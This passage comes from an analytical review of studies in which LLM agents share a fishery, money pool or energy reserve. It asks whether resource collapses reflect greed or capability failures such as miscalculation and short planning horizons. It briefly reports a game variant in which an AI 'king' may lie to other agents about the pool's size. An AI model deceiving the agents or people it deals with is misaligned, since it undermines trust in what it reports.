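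Piatti and colleagues tested the number and the appeal only in a combined sentence. If the number alone restored most of the gain and the appeal alone did little, the agents had lacked the calculation. If the appeal alone worked, agents whose catches followed the safe share as the stock changed could do the calculation but had needed prompting. Agents that simply took less, whatever the stock, would look more like agents whose motives had shifted. It would also be useful to test a deliberately wrong number. At 14 tons each, the lake's stock falls from 100 tons to 60, so an agent that takes 14 anyway is copying a figure it has not understood.

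### What the reproduction found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with eight of the original models and four others, three times per set-up. All eight passed or failed as before. The sentence again prevented collapse for GPT-3.5 and both Llama-3 models, helped Mistral-7B and did nothing for the two Llama-2 models. GPT-4o again survived with or without the sentence, which raised its catch from 71 tons per agent to 116. The pass and fail results are more reliable than the tonnages, since some of the collapsed runs have agents averaging 30 tons each in a single month from a lake that holds 20 tons per agent.

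Among the added models, DeepSeek-V3 did well without the sentence, catching 119 tons per agent. In all three GPT-4o-mini runs without the sentence, each of the five agents caught exactly 20 tons, and the lake was empty within a month. With the sentence, each caught exactly 120 tons over the year. The agents that caught 20 tons appear to have tried to share fairly by dividing all the fish in the lake equally.

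But a GPT-4o-mini agent gave a different account of the same 20 tons. When Curvo and colleagues put it in a group with DeepSeek-V3, it told the others that it had hoped the catch would help it get ahead. This apparent confession of greed may just echo an accusation, because it came straight after a DeepSeek-V3 agent had said that it understood the wish to maximise income. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of how it chose the number.

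In those mixed groups, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch to a sustainable level once a partner proposed a limit. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted the year in all three runs. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three survived, and with three or four, the lake was usually empty before anyone had spoken. An agent determined to take more would not have given way so easily. But its partner had supplied both a number and a request, so we again can't tell whether the agent needed help with the calculation or needed to be asked to take less.

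Piatti and colleagues (2024) also tested the effect of communication by having their four best models play without the monthly discussion. Over-usage, their measure of how often agents take too much, rose by 22 percent, and they conclude that communication is critical to cooperation. But survival fell by only about a month, which could easily be chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, all four models lasted at least as long without discussion, while in the river GPT-4o dropped from 9.2 months to 2.4. Over-usage is also an unreliable measure, because it gave very different scores to models that both drained the lake at once. Claude 3 Haiku scored 36 percent in the original fishery, and GPT-4o-mini scored 100 percent in the reproduction. Even a clear benefit from discussion would be consistent with both greed and miscalculation, because discussion lets one agent do the calculation for everybody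 and also lets the group agree to hold back.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed version of the fishery game, in which trash builds up in a shared house and each agent decides how much to remove, though removing it leaves that agent worse off. Eight of eleven models kept the house habitable for 12 months in every run, whereas only three of the same eleven had preserved the lake. Curvo and colleagues attribute the difference to loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Another possible explanation is that some models habitually name too large a number, which would empty the lake but clean the house. Greed doesn't explain the two results well, because a greedy agent would leave the trash to its housemates.

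### Runs without conversation or the hint

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' reasoning. They removed the conversation and the universalization sentence from GovSim, arguing that the sentence gives agents the reasoning being tested. Their agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model from 2026, and played 50 games in each story. They measured survival as the average share of the 12 rounds that a group lasted, so their figures are not comparable with the 2024 survival rates.

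Groups lasted 26.5 percent of the rounds with an ordinary prompt to reason and then act, and 85.2 percent with a reasoning template that Yuan and colleagues designed. The template has each agent note whether everyone draws on the same resource and whether what one agent takes is lost to the rest, then work out a division and take its own share. It contains no harvest figure or moral appeal, and the agents' stated goal was still to maximise their own long-run harvest. That makes it a cleaner test of capability than the universalization sentence, though an imperfect one, because telling an agent to settle a division of labour and keep to its share comes close to telling it to cooperate.

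Under the ordinary prompt, many agents asked for half the pool in the first round. They had calculated the regrowth correctly but had not accounted for the other four agents. A lone harvester can take 50 units and the remaining 50 will grow back to 100, but five agents each requesting 50 would exhaust the pool.

Prompting the agents to think about one another did not reliably prevent collapse. Two of the prompts had agents predict what the others would do or intend, and these agents expected heavy harvesting and tried to harvest first. Under one of these prompts, the resource lasted only 16.4 percent of the rounds, less than under the ordinary prompt. If all five agents expect a scramble, all five are right, so the cause is neither greed nor bad arithmetic. Of all the failures in these studies, this one comes closest to a real conflict, although the agents are acting on a forecast and might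 stop if they expected restraint.

Agents that usually reason correctly can still collapse a shared resource, because a single mistake can be enough. When Yuan and colleagues extended the game to 120 rounds, half of the groups using their template had collapsed by round 12 in the pasture and by round 28 in the river. In most rounds the agents correctly divided the sustainable half of the stock by five, but then in one round they divided all of it. If the risk of such a slip is a constant *p* per round, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives a *p* of about 5.6 percent for the pasture and 2.4 percent for the river. Agents that reason correctly in 94 rounds out of 100 would therefore still ruin the pasture within 12 rounds in about half their games, and survival rates alone would not distinguish them from agents that had turned greedy.

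Other recent work changes the social arrangement among agents. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds leaders chosen by the agents. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns relationships between the agents and runs every member of a team on the same model, so that differences in ability alone cannot create leaders and followers. That precaution is sensible, but such designs also need the number-only control, because an agent that defers to a leader who has worked out the safe share will look as cooperative as one that cares about the group.

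Newer models do better in the fishery. In 2024, 16 of 80 fishery runs lasted the full year. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* tested eight newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral in a version where each agent also needs seven tons a month to survive. Without the power to make laws, 29 of 40 runs lasted to the end. An agent that starves stops fishing, which eases the pressure on the lake, so a fairer measure is the number of runs that finished with nobody starving, which was 21 (52.5 percent). With the power to make laws, the share was 75 percent, but the difference is not statistically significant after the paper corrects for multiple comparisons.

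If the old collapses were mostly capability failures, we would expect this kind of improvement. It is not proof, because newer models have also been trained differently in how to treat others, and some may have been trained on text about GovSim, whose code and prompts are public. Three specific behaviours are stronger evidence, because greed does not explain any of them very well. GPT-4o fished more after a supposed appeal to restraint, GPT-4o-mini divided the whole lake equally, and agents in 2026 took the right amount for a lake with one fisherman. The question is still open for Llama-3-70B, which had the safe share available but did not keep to it.

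## Does passing a quiz on the rules rule out a capability failure?

Llama-3-70B could calculate the safe share of the lake and still emptied it, so a model can work out the right answer and not play by it. This is a problem for the many studies that rely on a comprehension check, a set of questions with known answers about the rules, the current state, past moves or payoffs. Researchers ask these questions outside the game or alongside each move. A model that answers correctly and then plays badly has passed the check, but this does not establish that it understood the game and that its bad play was deliberate.

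### What the questions cover

In a prisoner's dilemma, every sequence of cooperation and defection is legal, so the moves alone can't show whether a model followed the payoffs. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) therefore quizzed Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in every round of three 100-round games. They asked about the rules (the lowest payoff available in a round), the history (what a player did in round 5) and the running totals (how often a player had cooperated). Most scores were between 80 and 100 percent.

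The researchers achieved the high quiz scores partly by using the quiz to fix the prompt. In an early version, Llama 2 had to add up the points itself and did badly. Once the prompt stated each player's total score, its answers were nearly perfect. Without the quiz, the researchers could have mistaken those counting errors for deliberate behaviour.

Good quiz answers did not guarantee sensible play. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds, which is the only sensible reply. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but with the full history it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. Shortening the history therefore removed what looked like forgiveness, although the objective stayed the same. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 both favoured cooperative-sounding options and made poor use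 of long prompts.

Later studies reused these questions. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), accuracy was nearly always above 80 percent. The supplement to *Indirect tipping* (2026) is more useful because it breaks the scores down by question. All four of its models gave the lowest and highest payoffs correctly every time. They scored 97, 93, 76 and 68 percent when asked how often a player had chosen a given action. A player needs that count to follow a strategy such as retaliating after a third defection.

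*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found a much wider spread when it put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, about a simulated race between AI developers:

| What the question required | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Working out the next state | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

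On a quiz made up of only the first two rows, this model would have appeared competent. Those rows mostly test reading, because the prompt contains the answer. The other three, like the game, require the model to use what it has read.

### Right answers, wrong moves

A model may work out the right move and still not make it. Tasks with no other player show this most clearly, since there is nobody to exploit. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures this "knowing-doing gap" with a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it must learn. The model first calculates a score for each option from a formula and then picks one. It counts as "knowing" if its scores are right and as "doing" if it picks the option with the highest score.

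*PaperGuide* (2026) ran a version with three options. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7 percent of steps, and in those steps it chose the best option 41.6 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in a grid world where a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then went that way anyway. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they are hard to explain by motive.

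The gap also appears in games with an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play simple repeated games against an opponent with fixed habits. They estimated what each model had worked out about those habits, both by asking it and by training a simple statistical predictor on its internal activity. Playing the best move given the internal estimate would have earned more points than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games, and the models' stated estimates showed the same pattern. The researchers had instructed the models to maximise their own points, so the models' poor play hurt their own results. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to reason, and part of the shortfall came from a bias towards one letter.

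Sometimes, though, the quiz and the game involve different goals. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game where six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability *p*. Players who each pay a fair share of 20 reach the target and keep 20, while players in a group that pays nothing keep 40 × (1 − *p*) each on average, so paying is better on average only when *p* is above one half.

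In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of these two strategies had the higher average payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But in the game, they paid about 20 units whether the risk was 10 or 90 percent.

But the game prompt never told the players to maximise their average payoff. When Huynh and colleagues told them that only their own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku's payments at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Both models could evidently stop making payments that gained them nothing when given a reason to. At 10 percent risk they still paid about 20 units, although paying nothing would have left them with 36 on average instead of 20. That may be a failure to act on what they knew, or a strong aversion to risk.

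Grok 4.20's behavior is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules, because it mostly answered that keeping the money paid more and then gave nearly all of it away. Even when the risk was zero and the cash goal was stated, it gave away 36.7 of its 40 units, which helped nobody.

### The king that passed

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* relies more on a quiz than any of these other studies. Its author, Abhilekh Borah, built SovSim, a simulation in which four copies of a model share a $120 pool for up to 12 months. Each month, each copy can take up to $30, in multiples of $3, and whatever is left doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool is gone. As in GovSim, the group can safely take half, which is $60 from a full pool, or $15 each.

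In the equal-power game, all four agents choose at once. In the boss game, three choose first and the fourth sees their choices before taking up to $30. In the king game, the last agent, called the king, may take everything the other three, called peasants, leave in the pool. Another version also lets the king lie about the size of the pool.

Borah ran each game five times per model. The table gives averages for the six models that also took the quiz, all from 2024 and 2025. The king's share is the average fraction of the remaining pool that the king took each month.

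| Model | Months survived, equal power | Months survived, king | King's share | Group's total payoff, king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 29.7% | $953 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 41.9% | $551 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 37.5% | $185 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 2.0 | 40.0% | $62 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 1.2 | 90.0% | $54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 1.0 | 96.1% | $42 |

The quiz had four tests of 50 questions each: choosing a sustainable amount, spotting a false announcement by the king, calculating next month's pool, and choosing between taking the maximum now and following a sustainable plan that yielded more in total. GPT-4o-mini scored 100 percent on the first test, yet its pool collapsed within one or two months whenever there was a king. All six models were nearly perfect at calculating next month's pool and scored 92 to 96 percent on the choice of plan.

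In the equal-power game, models that scored higher on the first test tended to survive longer (r = 0.74, p = 0.091). That correlation depends on o4-mini, which had the lowest score (82 percent), because the other five models all survived the full year. Under unequal power, survival fell as the leader's share rose (r = −0.93, p = 0.008). Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not a failure of reasoning, drives the collapses.

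The −0.93 correlation matches an average over all three unequal games. For the king game alone, the correlation calculated from the table is about −0.69. Even a perfect correlation would not support the conclusion, because the leader's share only measures how much the leader took, which is high whether a king miscalculates or is greedy. The share is also partly linked to survival by construction, since taking nearly everything leaves less than $12.

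A better test is whether emptying the pool was in the king's interest. Each agent's monthly payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left at the end. Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, for a net gain of $0.25. Each of the other three agents also loses $0.75. So the agents have a real conflict of interest within each month, and in the final month a selfish king should take everything. A selfish king should also take everything in the experiment the rule comes from, where people played only once.

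In one run, though, the GPT-4o-mini king took $72 of the $78 the peasants had left, with 11 months still to go. It earned $24 plus a quarter of the remaining $6, or $25.50, and the pool was gone. Had it taken $18, the remaining $60 would have grown back to $120, and it would have earned $6 + $15 = $21. Taking $72 therefore earned it only $4.50 more. If the peasants had kept taking the same amount, a patient king could have earned $21 a month for 11 months and then taken all $78 in the last, for a total of $257.

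The patient plan would have earned the king more even if the peasants had all taken their maximum the next month. That would still have left $30, worth $10 to the king, and $21 + $10 = $31 is more than $25.50. So if the king's goal is to maximise its total income, the grab is not a good plan, whatever the king believes about the peasants.

The group totals support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's groups made $953, or about $238 per agent, with nearly equal shares. GPT-4o-mini's groups made $42 in total, so even a king that had taken all of it would have earned less than a fifth of what the average GPT-4o agent did.

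The king seems to have taken later months into account, although the printed prompts did not ask it to maximise its total. Before giving its answer, it explained that taking $72 left "a reasonable amount in the pool for regeneration", whereas a king concerned only with the current month would have taken all $78. The prompts state the number of months remaining but define only "your payoff this month", and they do not mention the $12 limit that the quiz uses. Even without that limit, the remaining $6 would have doubled only to $12.

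A GPT-4o-mini king in the lying version made a clearer mistake. With $93 available, it wrongly assumed that it would receive a quarter of the pool after doubling. It tried taking $90, $87, $84 and $81, found that its supposed payoff rose with each smaller amount, from $31.50 to $33, and declared $81 the maximum. It should have tried still smaller amounts, since by its own formula taking $33 would have left $60 to double, for a supposed payoff of $11 + $30 = $41. Even a greedy king would therefore have preserved the pool if it had finished the calculation.

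Borah's analysis of the reasoning traces attributes GPT-4o-mini's collapses to planning for only a single round. That is a capability failure, because a king that wanted just as much but planned further ahead would have held back. Playing the role of a tyrant doesn't explain the collapses, since the king still took 98 percent of what was left when it was renamed "Agent D".

The Llama-3.3-70B agents meant to cooperate but did not adjust as the pool shrank. In one run, three peasants took $15 each and the king took $60, leaving a pool of $30 for the next month. The peasants then took $9 each, or $27 in total, when the safe total for all four agents was $15.

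The conclusion fits o3 and o4-mini better. Their peasants often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so each should take the full $30. That decision is right if the forecast is right, so their pools could collapse without anyone making an arithmetic error. The forecast could be too pessimistic, though. In one o3 run, the king took only $9 to leave exactly $60.

### Matching the quiz to the game

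SovSim's quiz was easier than its game. The first test asked for an equal share of the safe total, and that share is an eighth of the pool. A king moving last has to work out how much it can take, given what the peasants have already taken, while leaving half the pool. The first test also accepted any positive amount up to the safe share, so a model that always answered $3 would have been right whenever the pool held at least $24. The last test named the sustainable plan as one of two options, while a king in the game had to think of it unprompted.

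A pass therefore shows only that the model can answer that question in that form. It rules out some explanations, such as not knowing that the pool doubles, but it doesn't show that the model will look up the rule, combine it with the others' moves and act on the result. Sobotka and colleagues found that the larger models identified an opponent's type more than 75 percent of the time when this took one step of inference, but less than 65 percent of the time when it took two. Models also got worse at revising their estimates as a game went on, which a quiz given in the first round will miss.

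A model can also score high on a quiz and still make ruinous errors. A model with the same error rate as the agents that ruined half their pastures in the extended GovSim games would get about 47 of 50 quiz questions right.

Failing a quiz is stronger evidence than passing one, but only if the game requires the missing skill and the question is fair. In SovSim's lie-detection test, GPT-4o-mini scored 6 percent and Llama-3.3-70B scored 4 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent, so these models may have given the same verdict almost every time or had trouble with the format. Even a real failure may not explain how a model plays. In Huynh and colleagues' study, Qwen3-235B mostly answered that paying nothing earned more, which is wrong at high risk, but in the game it typically paid its share for nine rounds and did not pay in the tenth.

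The most informative quiz would use prompts from real runs, such as the one the king received just before it emptied the pool. One copy of the model would get the full history and the request for a move, and another would get the same text with a question about the consequences of that move. Researchers should keep the answers out of the game, as Huynh and colleagues did, because a question about next month's pool may remind the agent to think about it. If the model fails the question, greed isn't needed to explain the move. If it passes, the researcher still has to find out whether it made the calculation when choosing its move.

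Another approach removes the load of live play instead of reproducing it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a complete strategy for the prisoner's dilemma in plain English, which GPT-4o then turned into code. They asked for complete strategies because models choosing one move at a time can fail to notice even an opponent that copies them. Many of the written strategies included working code to detect such patterns. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues had each model translate its own strategy and kept any code that ran, even if its logic was poor. A written strategy is better evidence of what a model would try to do than of how it would play live. If the strategy preserves the pool but the same model empties it when choosing month by month, the model is probably failing to carry out its plan.

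## Can agents understand the rules and still fail to look ahead?

The king that emptied its pool planned badly, because a selfish king that looked further ahead would have held back. In other games, a selfish expert would empty the resource at once. A collapse therefore suggests poor foresight only if a selfish but fully competent agent would have acted differently.

### A selfish expert at the lake

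GovSim's fishery is simple enough to solve by hand. All five agents would rather catch 120 tons each over 12 months than 20 tons each in the first month, but whether selfish agents can achieve the larger catch depends on what they know about the end of the game.

Suppose everyone knows that month 12 is the last. Fish left in the lake after that are worthless, so every selfish agent asks for the whole stock in month 12. When requests exceed the stock, the harness hands out the fish at random, unit by unit, so each agent gets about a fifth. A ton that an agent leaves in the lake in month 11 becomes at most two tons, so the agent gets back at most about 2/5 of a ton. Catching that ton in month 11 gives the agent the whole ton, so every selfish agent asks for the whole stock that month too. The same reasoning applies to month 10, and so on back to the first month.

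This method, called backward induction, solves the last move first and then uses the answer to solve the one before it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses it to prove that selfish players who know which round is last never help each other in a game where helping lowers the helper's own payoff. Threats don't sustain cooperation at the lake either, because the only punishment available is to grab next month, which everyone is going to do anyway.

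The argument requires every agent to expect the others to reason the same way. If an agent's four neighbours will each take 10 tons a month whatever happens, it does best by taking 10 tons a month for 11 months and the remaining 60 in the twelfth, for a total of 170. If it takes 60 in the first month, its total is only 60. So even when the end is known, a selfish expert grabs early only if it expects others to do so.

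An uncertain end makes restraint easier to justify. Let *q* be the chance, after each month, that there will be another. An agent in a group that sustains the lake expects 10 + 10*q* + 10*q*² + … = 10/(1 − *q*) tons. A lone grabber takes the 60 tons that the others leave, once. Restraint pays if

10/(1 − *q*) ≥ 60, or *q* ≥ 5/6.

Impatience has the same effect as a risk that the game will end. A discount factor, *δ*, is the weight an agent gives to a ton next month relative to a ton now, and it changes the condition to *δq* ≥ 5/6. An agent that is 90 percent sure of another month and values next month's fish at 90 percent of this month's has *δq* = 0.81, which is below 5/6, so it should grab.

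The condition makes restraint possible for selfish agents but does not guarantee it, because an agent gains nothing by holding back if the other four are about to empty the lake.

### What GovSim's agents knew

Piatti and colleagues told GovSim's agents to think of income "in the long run over many months" and gave them no end date. The agents had no last month to reason back from, so backward induction does not justify taking too much early.

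Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected this mistake in their own work. Their first release compared the models' cooperation with the mutual defection that backward induction predicts when players know which round is last. But the players saw only the current round number and were never told that the game had 15 rounds. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, and a partner that responds to one defection by defecting for good, a selfish player does at least as well by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. The sustained cooperation they observed is therefore consistent with competent, selfish play, and they now report it as a behavioural finding instead of a departure from rational play.

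In GovSim, the agents' expectations about one another matter more than the end date, because they fish once before they can talk. Suppose an agent thinks that another may grab all the fish in the first month, but that if nobody does, everyone will hold back for the rest of the year. In the worst case for a restrained agent, exactly one other agent grabs, and the restrained agent gets 10 tons instead of the roughly 35 it would have got by grabbing too. If nobody else grabs, restraint earns 120 tons over the year and grabbing earns 60. Restraint risks 25 tons to gain 60, so a selfish expert should hold back unless it thinks the chance of a grab is above 60/85, or about 71 percent.

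A collapse in the first month could therefore come from incompetent agents or from selfish experts, but an expert would have to be very pessimistic about its neighbours to act this way. The size of each agent's request can help distinguish the two. An expert that expects the others to take as much as they can should ask for all 100 tons, since a larger request never reduces its catch. An agent that asks for exactly 20 is probably dividing the 100 tons equally among the five agents. GovSim records both what each agent asked for and what it caught, so anyone with the logs can check. In the later runs where every GPT-4o-mini agent caught exactly 20 tons, the agents had almost certainly asked for 20, because random rationing would have left them with uneven catches.

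### Do models respond to the end of a game?

A competent selfish player should cooperate less when the game is likely to end sooner. Google's Gemini models did so in the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), where players repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. When the chance that any round was the last rose from 10 to 25 percent, Gemini's rate of returning to cooperation after a successful defection fell from 20.2 to 12.8 percent. At 75 percent, it defected unconditionally. Because Gemini's defections followed the chance of ending so closely, poor foresight is unlikely to explain them. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as that chance rose from 10 to 25 percent, which could mean that they valued cooperation for its own sake or that they ignored how soon the game might end.

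Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models can respond to whether a game is described as finite or indefinite without acting on when it will end. Qwen 2.5 models, an older open family, played a ten-round public-goods game. They gave more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it described a finite one, but they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt announced it. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working one out from where they are in the game.

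But a last round requires no foresight. Each token a player keeps in Teo's game is worth 1 to that player, and each token it contributes returns 0.4, so a selfish player can choose correctly without thinking about any other round. Models that still contribute in the last round may be inclined to give. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), some of the 25 models still cooperated in most final rounds of ten-round games, and their reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. The study could not rule out that these models don't apply backward induction to cooperation. Cooperation that breaks down several rounds before a known end would be better evidence that a model is reasoning backward from the end. Failing to reason this way can also help the group, since it removes one of the reasons to act selfishly in early rounds.

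When the end is remote, poor foresight should have the opposite effect. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents that each round had a very high chance, typically 99 percent, of being followed by another, and asked them to aim for long-term cumulative reward. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, agents still cooperated less as they saw more past rounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, cooperated 92 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21 percent when it could see 80.

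To test whether short-sighted reasoning was responsible, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from a public-goods game. With 80 past rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which it had not trained on. This is good evidence that the original model could have done better by reasoning differently, but weaker evidence that its problem was a lack of foresight, because 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation. The model may have learned a general habit of cooperating, which would also carry over to new games. A useful control would be to train another copy on cooperative examples that never mention the future.

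### Draining a shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared agents directly with a selfish expert whose choices were calculated. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 each managed one user's electricity. Every user had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it could switch off. Each user could cover the missing 2.75 kWh by drawing on a shared reserve, switching things off or buying expensive power from the grid. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They did not ask for cooperation, but they warned that heavy use of the reserve would lower its future capacity for everyone. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

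The reserve could hold 60 kWh and began half full. Its daily renewable inflow was *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* its capacity and *r* the renewal rate. Inflow is zero when the reserve is full or empty and peaks when it is half full. In four conditions, the researchers kept the group's demand at 11 kWh and varied only *r*, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak inflow. A fifth condition combined faster renewal with higher demand, which was again 1.2 times the peak.

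The table shows the reserve gap, the average proportional shortfall below the half-full level. Zero means the reserve never ended a night below that level. The last two columns give the gap calculated for self-interested users with two discount factors.

| Demand ÷ peak inflow | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, *δ* = 0.90 | Selfish, *δ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
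| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.000 |
| 1.2, fast renewal | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.000 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until demand exceeded peak inflow, so they do not drain every reserve they are given. When demand was 1.2 times peak inflow and renewal was ordinary, 29 of 30 runs nearly emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20. This hurt the agents themselves, who used more than 93 percent of their expensive grid power in the second half of the run.

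The users could have avoided this with a small cut in demand. At a ratio of 1.2, peak inflow was 9.17 kWh, which left the group 1.83 kWh short each night, or 0.46 kWh per user. As long as the reserve stayed near half full, each user could have covered its share by switching off less than a sixth of its flexible demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to see who would make that sacrifice. Both give each round a penalty equal to the grid power used plus half of the demand switched off, and both weight later rounds by a discount factor. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to minimise their total penalty. In the second, which economists call open access, each user minimises only its own penalty. A program searches for a policy that would leave one user better off if the others didn't change theirs, adds it to the options, and repeats until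 it finds no such policy.

At a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested users preserve the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, self-interested users drain it whenever demand exceeds peak inflow. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the models' behaviour, because sufficiently patient selfish users would have kept the reserve. The result is approximate. The calculated users follow fixed policies in an endless game, and the program stops once it can find no switch that improves a user's result by more than about 5 percent, so it would miss a free rider who gains less than that.

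### Impatience or a planning fault?

The models deplete the resource much as selfish users who care too little about later rounds would, but an agent can also neglect the future because it doesn't plan that far ahead. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) separates temporal preference, how much an outcome's value depends on when it arrives, from time horizon, the future moment at which the agent assesses outcomes. A fisherman who cares about next year's catch as much as this month's, but plans only to the end of the month, has a short horizon, which is a capability failure, rather than impatience, which is a preference.

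An agent's moves alone may not show whether it cares little about the future or fails to plan for it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, built a statistical model that estimates what an agent values together with how it decides, including how heavily it discounts the future and how often it plans only one step ahead. An agent with a discount factor of zero makes exactly the same choices as one that cannot see past the current round. In less extreme cases, different mixes of discounting and short-sighted planning can still explain the same moves, and Abels and colleagues say that their method does not establish a unique separation. The method also starts from the assumption that agents plan well, so ambiguous evidence will tend to count as a preference.

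The researchers told some agents to care only about the environment, which corresponds to an environmental weight of 1. The estimated weight was 0.985 in a game about preventing a collective loss, but 0.423 in a shared-resource game. The instruction was the same in both, so the agents may have had trouble translating it into choices when the stock changed from round to round. The statistical model may also fit that game badly. Either way, someone who saw only the estimate of 0.423 would conclude that the agents cared about money.

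An agent may also act impatiently because it is imitating people. In an exchange reproduced in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a small sum now and 20 cents in four weeks, and it agreed to wait only once the immediate offer had dropped to 14 cents. It later explained that it had no preference of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. Preferring 15 cents now to 20 cents in four weeks implies a discount factor of at most 0.75, below the 5/6 that a selfish fisherman needs. A model that discounted the future this way in GovSim would empty the lake even if it expected the game to last forever and made no mistakes. The model's explanation may be wrong, but it suggests an easy test, which is to tell the agent how much weight to give the future.

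A stable preference should also produce about the same discount factor in different conditions. At ratios of 1.1 and 1.2 with ordinary renewal, each model's factor stays about the same. GPT's gaps match those of selfish users with a factor between 0.91 and 0.92 in both cases, Gemini's match 0.90 to 0.91, and Grok's match about 0.90. But users with a factor of 0.90 do better with fast renewal than with slow renewal, while all three models do worse, with gaps more than three times the benchmark's. A fixed degree of impatience can't easily explain both sets of results.

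Another possible explanation is that the prompt described the inflow incompletely. The agents were told that the reserve gets "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", which is accurate only when the reserve is at least half full. Below half full, the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, which neither the prompt nor the information supplied each round mentioned. The agents saw the current inflow but no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't watch it fall. A patient and competent agent that believed the prompt might have expected a low reserve to refill quickly. The calculated users worked from the true equation, so part of the difference between them and the models may come from missing information.

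The agents also could not coordinate, because they could not send messages or see what the others drew. They could not agree that each would save half a kilowatt-hour, or tell whether the others were saving. An agent that saves alone makes the whole sacrifice, and most of the benefit goes to the other three. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, partial understanding of renewal and failure to coordinate could each produce the same depletion, and that their experiment can't distinguish between them.

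One test kept the objective fixed and gave the agents more opportunity to plan. At a ratio of 1.2, higher reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which points to a capability failure, at least in part. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was statistically significant. Those two models may have been impatient, or extra reasoning may not have helped because they were reasoning from the same misleading description.

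A more decisive experiment would first correct the description of the inflow, then put a single agent in charge of all four users. That agent has nobody to exploit or mistrust, so if it still drains the reserve, conflict cannot be the cause. To tell impatience from poor planning, the researchers could show it a forecast of the reserve under its proposed plan. An agent that drains the reserve even after seeing the later shortages probably gives too little weight to the future, while one that changes its plan had failed to foresee them. If the single agent preserves the reserve but four separate agents do not, the researchers could then let the four talk.

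### Costs now, returns later

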